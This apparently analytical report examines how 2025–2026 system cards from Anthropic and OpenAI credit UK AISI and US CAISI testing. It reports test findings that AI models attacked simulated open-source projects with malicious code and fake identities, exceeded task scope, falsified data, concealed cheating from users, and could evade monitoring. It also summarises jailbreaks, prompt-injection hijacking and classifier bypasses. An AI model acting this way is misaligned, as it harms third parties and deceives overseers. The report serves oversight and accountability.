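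Companies have good reason to reuse a sentence that their lawyers and press officers, and perhaps the institutes, have already approved. OpenAI used the same opening for o1, which could mean that the wording came from the institutes, though OpenAI may have borrowed it from Anthropic. Readers learn little about a particular release from a sentence that fits any release. Departures from the standard wording, such as the claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety level and the list of subjects for Opus 4, are more informative.

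Anthropic's August 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 keeps the heading "Third party assessments", and the section shares a page with a summary of the cyber results and a closing statement on safety. The institutes became more prominent from September 2025. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has a separate subsection for UK AISI. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 include a section on red-teaming with CAISI among the biological evaluations.

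The third-party section for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, is two sentences long. Anthropic wrote that "external government partners" had evaluated earlier models before deployment, but that it had not arranged this for Sonnet 4.6 because it "is not a frontier model". The section does not name the institutes, but a cross-reference points to the Opus 4.6 card.

In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it remained committed to regular safety testing of "all frontier models". It repeated the phrase with small changes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, and again for Sonnet 4.6, where it directly follows the statement that no government had tested the model. The two statements are consistent because the commitment covers only frontier models, and Anthropic decides which of its models those are. In June 2024, by contrast, Anthropic arranged UK testing of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though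 its policy did not require a full evaluation of that model.

By October 2026, Anthropic had also credited the institutes for helping to create a benchmark. Its summary of Claude Haiku 5.5 reported results on the benchmark, which UK AISI and CAISI created with Gray Swan to test prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read (Anthropic, 2026). The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1%, down from 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic presented this result as one of its own safety evaluations, not as a government finding.

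### What readers can infer

An acknowledgement that reports no findings shows that a company gave a named government body access to some version of a model before release. This is worth knowing because companies give such access voluntarily.

Such an acknowledgement doesn't establish how deep the testing went, since "pre-deployment testing" could describe any of the British institute's tiers. Some readers have tried to infer the depth from what a company left out. When the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, Stein-Perlman (2024) concluded in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that UK AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access", since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. He pointed out that the company had described its techniques for getting past refusals as internal.

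Stein-Perlman thought this was better than nothing, but worried that testers with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later find with more time and better methods. He noted that Google DeepMind had let its outside testers turn the safety filters down or off.

The worry is sound, and the inference about access may be right, but it assumes that Anthropic would have publicized more generous access. The October addendum gives some reason to doubt that, because Anthropic didn't mention there that the institutes had covered four areas, a fact that would have reflected well on the company. It could have left out details of the access in June too.

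Anthropic (2025) later said in general terms that outside evaluators use its API, the interface through which software developers connect to its models. This doesn't settle the question either, because a company can offer a helpful-only model through an API as easily as the ordinary one.

A reader can't infer the test results from an acknowledgement that only names the institutes. A company may leave out a good result for ordinary reasons, and it may release a model despite a serious problem if it decides it can manage the problem. Readers also can't infer that the testing affected the release decision. Anthropic claimed that it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but did not identify anything that had changed.

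### Borrowed credibility

Bare acknowledgements can be criticised for giving a company credibility that comes from the institute's name. A reader who sees a government institute named close to the company's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release may take this as a sign of approval, whatever the tests found. In the October 2024 addendum, for instance, the sentence about the institutes comes just before the results, where Anthropic concluded that the model did not need stronger safeguards. Anthropic based that judgement on "our analysis", meaning its own, but a casual reader could easily think that two governments shared it.

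Naming an institute protects readers mainly against false statements, because the institute can contradict them. If OpenAI had invented the tests of o1, officials in London or Washington could quickly have denied it, whereas nobody in particular can deny a claim about "external experts". But the o1 sentence was true, so an institute that disliked the impression it gave would have had to object to an accurate sentence about its own work. Under OpenAI's terms, it would also have needed the company's approval to publish its pre-release findings. The institutes did publish their own accounts of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but readers could count less on getting such accounts in 2026, when the American centre had reportedly been told to pause its public reports.

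The other defence is confidentiality, since a company may have no right to publish more. That can justify leaving out a result, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out the subjects tested or the kind of model version, since OpenAI disclosed both for o3 without apparent harm. A company can also still admit that it is holding results back, as OpenAI did for o1, or add that taking part in tests is not an endorsement, as OpenAI did for o3-mini. Each of these disclosures takes a sentence or less, and together they would answer most of the complaint.

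A company criticized for mentioning an institute could respond by dropping the name, and readers would lose their best lead for checking the claim. It makes more sense for critics to ask companies to keep the name and add the version tested, the subjects covered and the reason for any missing results.

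## Capability and behaviour findings credited to the institutes

OpenAI's o1 card had a single sentence on the institutes' work, but by 2026 the company was publishing far more. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the model on 3 September 2026, has two sections on tests by UK AISI, one on Astra's alignment and the other on how well people could monitor it. Both report findings credited to UK AISI and describe their limits at some length. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

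### An attack on simulated open-source projects

UK AISI built a new test for Astra based on recent cases in which AI models had carried out supply-chain attacks on real open-source projects. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The institute had seen an attempt of this kind in its own cyber tests in July, but OpenAI did not say which cases the new test drew on.

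In each run, Astra faced a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could keep working on the problem or go onto the internet to look for another way to solve it. The whole scenario was simulated. Other language models generated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real network or project.

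When the rules of the challenge did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It made legitimate contributions to a project to build trust, then wrote malicious code and submitted it. It also created fake identities to deceive the developers. After UK AISI changed the rules to prohibit internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

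The drop suggests that Astra mostly treated anything the rules didn't forbid as allowed. That is easier to deal with than ignoring plain instructions, because the people who set its tasks can write clearer rules. But people often leave rules incomplete, and a human taking a hacking test would hardly need to be told not to attack strangers' software. In the two remaining runs, Astra went ahead despite the clearer rule. Two cases are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

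The institute also read Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts. In a subset of runs more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra considered the scope of the challenge every time and still often went beyond it, so failing to think about the limits doesn't explain the attacks.

Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. OpenAI did not give the totals behind these percentages, so it is unclear whether the 27% is a share of all the runs. Attacks occurred in 12% of the 499 runs, so the 27% must measure something else. It may refer to the smaller subset, or it may count actions less serious than an attack.

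### Doubts about the result

The biggest doubt is whether Astra believed the environment was real. It frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. The section includes this caveat, along with the counterpoint that in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went out of scope. A model may therefore still be dangerous in a real environment even if it describes that environment as simulated.

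UK AISI was running follow-up experiments on this question when the card came out. OpenAI revised the card several times in September, but the changes it listed include no results from those experiments.

Two further limits stated in the section are that models may behave differently outside a simulation and that the institute tested only a small range of undesired behaviours, so it could have missed others.

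OpenAI did not specify which version of Astra the institute tested, how long the testing lasted or whether the model's cyber safeguards were on. It did report that Apollo Research, the private tester whose results come next in the card, had a near-final version for three days, with a visible chain of thought for two of them. References to Astra's "raw" chain of thought imply that UK AISI could also read the model's full reasoning, but OpenAI did not state this directly.

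UK AISI also ran an older set of tests in which Astra helps with AI safety research inside a simulated AI company. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging the research unprompted and very few refusals to help. This is reassuring, but OpenAI did not give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how often Astra could sabotage research without these tests detecting it.

Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about one in 600, of a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. A tester who ran the task only a few hundred times could easily have seen no falsification by Astra.

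A clean result on these tests also does little to distinguish Astra from earlier models. According to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis, the institute had previously found no confirmed research sabotage in any of four frontier models. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, had often refused to take part in the research, so Astra's willingness to help may be the bigger change.

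### OpenAI's own test of the same temptation

OpenAI had run a similar test with a very different result. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges, and planted a second flag in a part of the test system that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI designed the test after an incident that summer in which its agents, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

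Both tests gave Astra a very hard hacking problem and an improper way around it. Astra never used the workaround in OpenAI's test but used it 60 times in UK AISI's. Transformer, a news site about AI, quoted one possible explanation from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. He was not encouraged that particular kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost zero between the two models. To him it looked like "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI suppressing specific problems and leaving the underlying drives in place.

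The institute's result fits this explanation, since Astra behaved badly in a setting that differed from OpenAI's. But OpenAI wrote that it had not built training exercises to target the bait test or reproduce the incident. Its training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and it presented the test as a check on whether the effect of that training carried over. The faults that Astra noticed in UK AISI's simulation may also explain part of the difference between the two results. OpenAI warned that a zero on two planted services provides limited evidence about other tasks. UK AISI's section gives an example of why that warning was needed, and it contains the card's only comparable test from outside the company.

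### What UK AISI found about monitoring

UK AISI's second section is about whether anyone watching Astra could notice misbehaviour. The institute found that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, and that these are much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The rest of the passage heavily qualifies that finding. UK AISI did not directly test whether Astra succeeds in evading monitors, and it made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it was less sure what the capabilities would mean in practice. One estimate may also be too high because some of the test problems could have been in Astra's training data. Limited testing time restricted the depth of the institute's analysis, and OpenAI did not disclose how many days the institute had.

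Even with these limits, the institute found that Astra has an ability, but a model may seldom or never use an ability it has, so the finding does not mean that a government judged Astra impossible to supervise. The unfinished work still leaves a serious gap because people use Astra as an agent, and an agent that avoids notice could do more damage than a chatbot that does. OpenAI filled part of the gap by testing whether Astra could get past monitors when told to, but those results come from the developer.

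UK AISI's admission that it ran short of time is unusually useful, because without it readers would have learned less from the passage and the finding would have looked more authoritative.

### Whose words these are

It is hard to tell who wrote these two sections. Most sentences are in the third person ("UK AISI found"), as if OpenAI were describing someone else's work. But one sentence in the alignment section begins "We note", where "we" could mean the institute or, as it does elsewhere in the card, OpenAI.

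The sentence after those words is about other companies' models wrongly describing their environment as simulated. It weakens the convenient excuse that Astra attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, so a tester had more reason to write it than the developer did. But it calls those systems "non-OpenAI models", a phrase that comes more naturally to someone writing from inside OpenAI, or to a tester writing for an OpenAI document.

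A stronger clue appears in the monitoring section, where a remark about gaps in the reasoning available to monitors refers to the kind of monitoring that "AISI intends to use during cyber evaluations". OpenAI's staff may have known of this plan, but they had little reason to mention it. The institute's name also varies between "UK AISI", "AISI" and "the UK AISI", as it might if several people had drafted or edited the text.

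British usage in a system card is weak evidence that UK AISI wrote the passage. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the section on UK AISI's monitoring tests has the British "incentivised" and "favourable" alongside the American "behavior", which could be the result of some American editing of British text. But the Astra card's biology section, which describes OpenAI's own tests, also has the British "whilst".

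Most likely, the institute supplied much of the wording and OpenAI edited it, but the text doesn't prove this. That would fit either procedure OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute: agreed excerpts, or a company summary that the tester checks.

A developer can also influence what a tester publishes under its own name. METR (2026), the private evaluator that had earlier tested o3, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. UK AISI may have negotiated different terms, but a reader can't assume that a passage in a tester's voice includes everything the tester wanted to publish.

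For most purposes, exactly who wrote the text matters less than whether the institute accepted the wording. The detailed disclaimers suggest that the institute at least had a chance to protect itself from being misquoted, but they don't show that it chose which findings to include.

### Where the findings appear in the card

The Astra card opens with seven points that OpenAI calls the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. None mentions UK AISI or its supply-chain test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page with nearly the same seven points, doesn't either.

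The third point is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope", which is what UK AISI tested. UK AISI's result doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI was comparing Astra with its predecessor, and UK AISI's section gives no results for Sol on the new test. Astra could be a large improvement and still attack outsiders in 12% of such runs. But someone who reads only the overview won't learn about the attacks.

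The third point also includes a figure from OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 against 73). The simulation is far larger than UK AISI's test and closer to everyday use, which is a fair reason to put it first. UK AISI examined a rarer and more tempting situation, and one more sentence in the same point could have included its result.

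OpenAI made a stronger claim in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, than in its overview. The post introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Transformer's journalists contrasted that claim with UK AISI's findings, which they had to take from a section deep inside the card, after pages of OpenAI's own alignment results.

OpenAI's overview does include some bad news. Its fifth point is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, a concern UK AISI also raised in its second section. OpenAI presents this as the result of its own investigations and mentions the institute's supporting evidence only later, in the body of the card. But the overview leaves out another worrying conclusion, which came from the institute alone.

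### How OpenAI's passages changed during 2026

In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI credited findings to both governments but gave much more detail for one than the other. OpenAI opened each passage with "We collaborated", which makes clear who is speaking. It also specified that both institutes had a representative version of the launch model and another version with fewer refusals. UK AISI's sections in the Astra card lack this information about access.

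The results credited to UK AISI concern hacking. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The stated margins of error are wide, at about 13 and 20 percentage points respectively. These figures fit a set of 21 tasks, which would make the gap only four tasks. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on these tasks overall, but noted that the lead was within the margin of error.

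UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for observing an attack from start to finish. The attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that it would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it, and the best model on record had succeeded in three of ten.

The institute concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, once somebody had given it access. It cautioned that the test range lacked many of the defences found on real networks, so the scores might be too high, and that GPT-5.5 failed on a second range that imitated an industrial control system. It added that the scores might also be too low, because GPT-5.5 was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. An attacker with more money or time might therefore get better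 results.

The passages on CAISI, the American centre, include no scores. In cyber, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding software flaws. Its experts also questioned the model directly and saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the model could help expert biologists in imagined scenarios relevant to national security. The tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in this ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

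The biology finding is limited because it does not rule out improvement in particular areas and the comparison is with a considerably older model. A version with "reduced refusals" may still refuse some requests that a helpful-only model would answer, which could make GPT-5.5 look slightly weaker in the comparison than it is.

Secrecy could plausibly explain the missing biology figures, since the scenarios involved national security. It is a weaker explanation for the missing cyber figures, because OpenAI published UK AISI's scores on broadly similar tasks. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but CAISI may have stricter rules on publication or may have given OpenAI only a summary.

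In July, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gave UK AISI separate sections on alignment and monitoring, two subjects later covered for Astra. The institute found "minor indications" that GPT-5.6 Sol would secretly continue with sabotage, as well as signs of attempted cheating. It warned against close comparisons with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that relied on the models' reasoning, because it could read the full chain of thought only for Sol.

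According to the news site Forkast, UK AISI found that in 76% of the cases in which Sol actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. This can be consistent with "minor indications", because Sol may have continued sabotage in only a few cases. For Astra, OpenAI reported only whether the model began sabotage unprompted, so readers can't check whether it did better than Sol at refusing to continue.

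UK AISI's clearest behavioural finding about GPT-5.6 Sol came from a test in which the institute asked models to aim for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks. Sol often played down its cheating or left it out of messages to the user, while describing it as cheating in its reasoning. The institute concluded that monitoring works much better when the monitor can read the model's reasoning as well as see its actions.

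UK AISI called one of its monitoring results for Sol favourable. Two months later, Astra did much worse on the same measure, and OpenAI published that result too. This is only one measure, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI publishes only favourable government findings.

| Card | Findings credited to UK AISI | Findings credited to CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking, with scores | Hacking and biology, without scores |
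| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Alignment and monitoring | No entry in the table of contents |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment and monitoring | None; the text does not mention CAISI |

The table leaves out findings about safeguards. The entry for CAISI and GPT-5.6 is somewhat uncertain because that card's table of contents omits the lowest level of headings, where OpenAI put CAISI's results in the GPT-5.5 card.

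CAISI's absence from the Astra card is more striking, because cyber risk is central to CAISI's remit. Astra was the most capable hacking model OpenAI had released and the first it had rated Critical for hacking, but OpenAI published no government finding on its hacking ability. The card's outside evidence on hacking comes from Irregular, a private company, and its outside evidence on biology comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit. UK AISI had supplied detailed hacking scores for GPT-5.5, but the card credits it with none for Astra.

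The omission from the Astra card has several possible explanations. The institutes may have tested Astra's hacking ability and kept the results confidential, finished too late for the card, or spent their limited time on behaviour after the incidents of that summer. CAISI also lacked stable leadership, and officials had reportedly told it to pause its own public reports. None of this is in the card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several later cards and addenda, including one for a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so the omission doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had stopped publishing CAISI's findings.

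### Anthropic's division between the two institutes

Anthropic's later cards also treat the institutes separately. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has a subsection for UK AISI, and the Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards include CAISI among the biological evaluations. Readers can at least tell from this placement which subject CAISI tested, which they could not tell from Anthropic's earlier stock sentence alone.

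Outside testing can also change a developer's view of its models without the developer crediting a named institute. In the summaries of its autumn 2026 models, Anthropic wrote that in August it had raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It cited recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity testing.

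UK AISI's tests in late July, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, fit that description well. But the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents also fits it, and Anthropic did not identify the incidents in those summaries. A government finding may have helped change Anthropic's assessment of its models, but readers of the summaries cannot confirm this.

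## Safeguard weaknesses found by government testers and the fixes reported

A jailbreak gives developers much more to go on than a finding that their model is good at hacking. The tester hands over a working attack, engineers change the system, and anyone with the right access can run the attack again. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show engineers what to change, although the developer can still restrict who uses the model or strengthen the safeguards around it. If a government test changed something about a release, readers are most likely to see it in the safeguard findings.

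Security researchers handle flaws in ordinary software in much the same way, reporting them privately so that the company can fix them before the details become public. In September 2025 UK AISI, working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published a post on how far this approach could apply to AI safeguards. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the flaw, but an attacker can often rework a jailbreak that engineers have blocked. When a company writes that it has "patched" a jailbreak, it may therefore have removed the underlying weakness or only stopped one attack.

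### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code. As a precaution, the company treated it as capable of helping a novice cause severe biological harm, and added several layers of safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second AI model, the reasoning monitor, which checked whether the answer was safe to show the user. OpenAI also scanned conversations for abuse and banned offenders. A jailbreak that beats only the refusals is therefore much less serious than one that gets past every layer.

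OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes government testing of these safeguards. Both institutes had early access to prototypes and tried to get answers to biological queries that OpenAI supplied. UK AISI could also read the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, which made weaknesses easier to find. The work started on o3, an older model with an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, the testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven and would share the updated system for further testing.

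OpenAI attributed this finding and stated its consequence, which is more detail than it gave for o3 three months earlier. "They" could mean both institutes, but the surrounding sentences are about UK AISI, so CAISI may have found none of the seven. Further testing had yet to happen, so at launch readers had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked.

In its GPT-5 card, published in August, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the model's biological safeguards that it had not finished fixing at launch. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards and, OpenAI wrote, "is being patched".

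OpenAI added that anyone developing this jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. That is a reasonable defence against someone starting from scratch, but less so against someone who obtained the finished jailbreak, since an attack that evades every layer should set off few flags when it is used. In its closing discussion of the remaining risks, OpenAI considered "previously unknown universal jailbreaks" that people might discover after launch, but did not mention the one UK AISI had already discovered.

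### What OpenAI added in September 2025

On 12 September OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with the institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a much fuller account than either card. UK AISI had begun attacking the biological safeguards in May and continued through both launches, with meetings roughly every week. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
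- helpful-only versions of its models
- internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the monitor models
- test set-ups with particular safeguards, or the system that bans accounts, switched off

OpenAI mentioned the prototypes, the policy and the monitors' reasoning in the cards' passages on government testing, but not the helpful-only models or the suspended bans. Both affect how worrying the results are. With bans suspended, the institute's experts could fail hundreds of times without losing their account, which an ordinary attacker could not do. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this help.

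OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5. The dates also show how this is consistent with the longer safeguard work, which moved from one model to the next. OpenAI used the same monitor models for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, so a fix made for one product could protect the other. Work that continues across models is awkward to describe in a system card, which covers a single launch.

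OpenAI put the total at more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. This is consistent with the seven universal attacks in the July card, since the total covers a longer period and includes reports about other problems. UK AISI had found configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful material go in or come out without triggering moderation. OpenAI said it had made a range of changes to close these gaps, which neither card's section on government testing had described.

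Other reports led OpenAI to correct how it enforced its policies or to give its classifiers extra training. OpenAI also tested its monitors against a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and improved the monitors. It did not claim to have fixed everything. It wrote that it had "triaged" the reports, meaning assessed and prioritised them, and that "some" had led to each kind of fix. It did not mention the GPT-5 jailbreak it had been patching in August, so it is unclear from the post whether that fix worked.

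According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the period, an attack that evaded all of them required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags during its development. This favourable opinion from the tester, reported in the developer's words, is the closest the post comes to a retest result. It also implies that universal attacks were still possible.

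### Two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent

Only the post reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Its team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after release. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

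CAISI's staff used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws, but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If they had stopped at their first assessment, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that government experts had found nothing exploitable.

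OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report, the most precise timescale given for any fix credited to a government tester. OpenAI did not give the date of the report or say how long the flaws had been in the released product, so it is unknown how long users were exposed. It also did not say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix.

CAISI ran its tests after the launch, so the July card could hardly have included the result. But the card's passage on this kind of attack is much vaguer than OpenAI's later account of CAISI's findings. It said that "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing" had tried to hijack the agent, without naming any of them. OpenAI withheld the attacks and the resulting fixes to avoid guiding future attackers. Two months later, it described CAISI's attack in general terms, with a success rate and a repair time, without explaining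 how to carry it out. It could do so partly because it had already fixed the weakness, but the same would have been true of any weakness it had fixed before the July launch.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The company built its stricter ASL-3 safeguards around them. In a document on those safeguards, Anthropic said it was most concerned about highly effective universal jailbreaks.

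Government testers found jailbreaks of this type. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of weakness or attack, and what the company did about each:

| What the government testers found or built | What Anthropic said it did |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and false labels that misled early classifiers | Patched the weaknesses |
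| A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Restructured its safeguards |
| Requests in coded or altered text | Improved its detection systems |
| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

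The second row contains the most far-reaching consequence that either company reported. Anthropic wrote that the discovery of the jailbreak had led it to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness, rather than simply patch that one jailbreak. If that description is accurate, the testers' work changed the design of the system and would also have made it harder for attackers to use variants they found on their own.

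Anthropic credited the discoveries to "government red-teamers" without specifying whether CAISI or UK AISI made each one, when they were made, or how long they took. OpenAI was more precise about who had found what, while Anthropic gave more detail about what it had changed. Anthropic's testers had much the same access as OpenAI's, ranging from unprotected to fully protected models, and could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt. Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily at critical times. Anthropic continued to give the institutes its newest classifiers, so they could presumably check the restructured version, but it reported no result from such a check.

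The post names Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 among the models on which the institutes tested the classifiers before deployment, but the Opus 4 card's passage on the institutes does not list safeguards among the subjects tested. In its conclusions about the release, Anthropic wrote that government partners "will help validate our security measures", which is an odd use of the future tense if the institutes had already been attacking the classifiers for some time.

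The same card reports that when Anthropic's own staff repeated their biology prompts with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. This is reassuring, but the prompts were simple, obviously forbidden requests, which are far easier to catch than an expert's disguised attack. A sentence on the government testers' work would have helped readers see how little the perfect score proved.

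The safeguards chapter of Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1 reports a shortened set of the company's own tests, in English only, and mentions no government tester. The addendum's section on third-party assessments is long enough for an acknowledgement but hardly long enough to describe redesigned safeguards.

Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for leaving the jailbreak out of the Opus 4 card. The testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and the post doesn't date this one, so they may have found it after May. Anthropic also referred readers to a separate report for details of its ASL-3 protections. Even so, anyone who read only the cards would have missed the clearest evidence that government testing had changed Anthropic's safeguards. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) connected the testing to a different decision, reporting that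 the assessment behind the move to ASL-3 had included the institutes' joint tests. Anthropic had made a less definite link in the card.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that UK AISI could not verify

By April 2026, UK AISI was also attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for hacking. These were similarly layered, with a monitor to block the most dangerous answers. OpenAI also offered a less restricted service to security professionals whose identity it had checked.

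OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, dated 23 April 2026, describes UK AISI's test of the model's safeguards in four sentences. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made "several updates" to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked because of "a configuration issue in the version provided".

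Six hours is very little compared with earlier tests, although the comparison is rough. For GPT-5, 19 people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks in the biological safeguards. Only three of their 46 reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and its monitor would have blocked those three. UK AISI's team specialized in a different field, and OpenAI didn't say in the GPT-5.5 card how much inside information they had. If they had the kind of access UK AISI had in 2025, six hours of their work might equal weeks of work by an outsider.

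UK AISI's failed check did not establish whether OpenAI had stopped the jailbreak. OpenAI's engineers may well have run the attack themselves on the final version, but the passage gives no result from such a test. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't supply a correctly configured version before launch or soon afterwards. The card lists only one later update, made the day after launch, which concerns safeguards in the API. The wording about UK AISI matches the PDF that OpenAI published on release day.

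The passage on UK AISI's jailbreak leaves open whether anyone else confirmed the fix. The card's next passage covers separate campaigns by outside attackers and ends by saying that the final configuration blocked "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns". The phrase "from these campaigns" excludes UK AISI's jailbreak, which came from a different exercise, but a hurried reader could easily miss this and believe that somebody else had confirmed the fix.

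OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had an internal version of the same material when it concluded that the cyber safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently, so it probably knew of the jailbreak. OpenAI launched without waiting for the institute's confirmation. The group may have had unpublished evidence about the fix, or it may have decided that account bans and the other layers of safeguards made up for the doubt about the fix.

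UK AISI gave the same account publicly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the institute reported that the jailbreak had worked on all the malicious queries and that a configuration issue had kept the institute from verifying the final version. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also gives the six-hour figure, but it places the configuration issue in "the deployed version", whereas OpenAI placed it in the version it had provided for the test. If the fault was in the public product, ordinary users might have had weaker safeguards than OpenAI intended. However, OpenAI's wording is more likely to be exact, because The Decoder was summarising.

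Apart from that detail, the two organisations' accounts agree closely enough to suggest that they settled the facts, and perhaps some of the phrasing, together. This agreement gives readers good reason to trust OpenAI's description of the test, but it adds no evidence about whether the fix worked, because the institute had no more to report on that than OpenAI did.

### New jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

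Less than three months later, OpenAI published a more detailed and more worrying passage on UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6. Over several rounds, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round up to that point, and its experts often needed only hours to do so. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not seem to make the model any worse at hacking.

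These are the attacks OpenAI had most wanted to stop. In the same card, it explained that it was less worried about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because a serious cyber-attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps and an attacker would have to find a new jailbreak for each one. With a universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long task, the attacker doesn't have to do this.

UK AISI had considerable help that a criminal would not have. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Four private testing organisations also had the monitor's reasoning and the immediate labels, and OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated "all findings" from their tests before launch. About UK AISI's jailbreaks, it wrote only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific ones reported,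 without saying whether it had succeeded.

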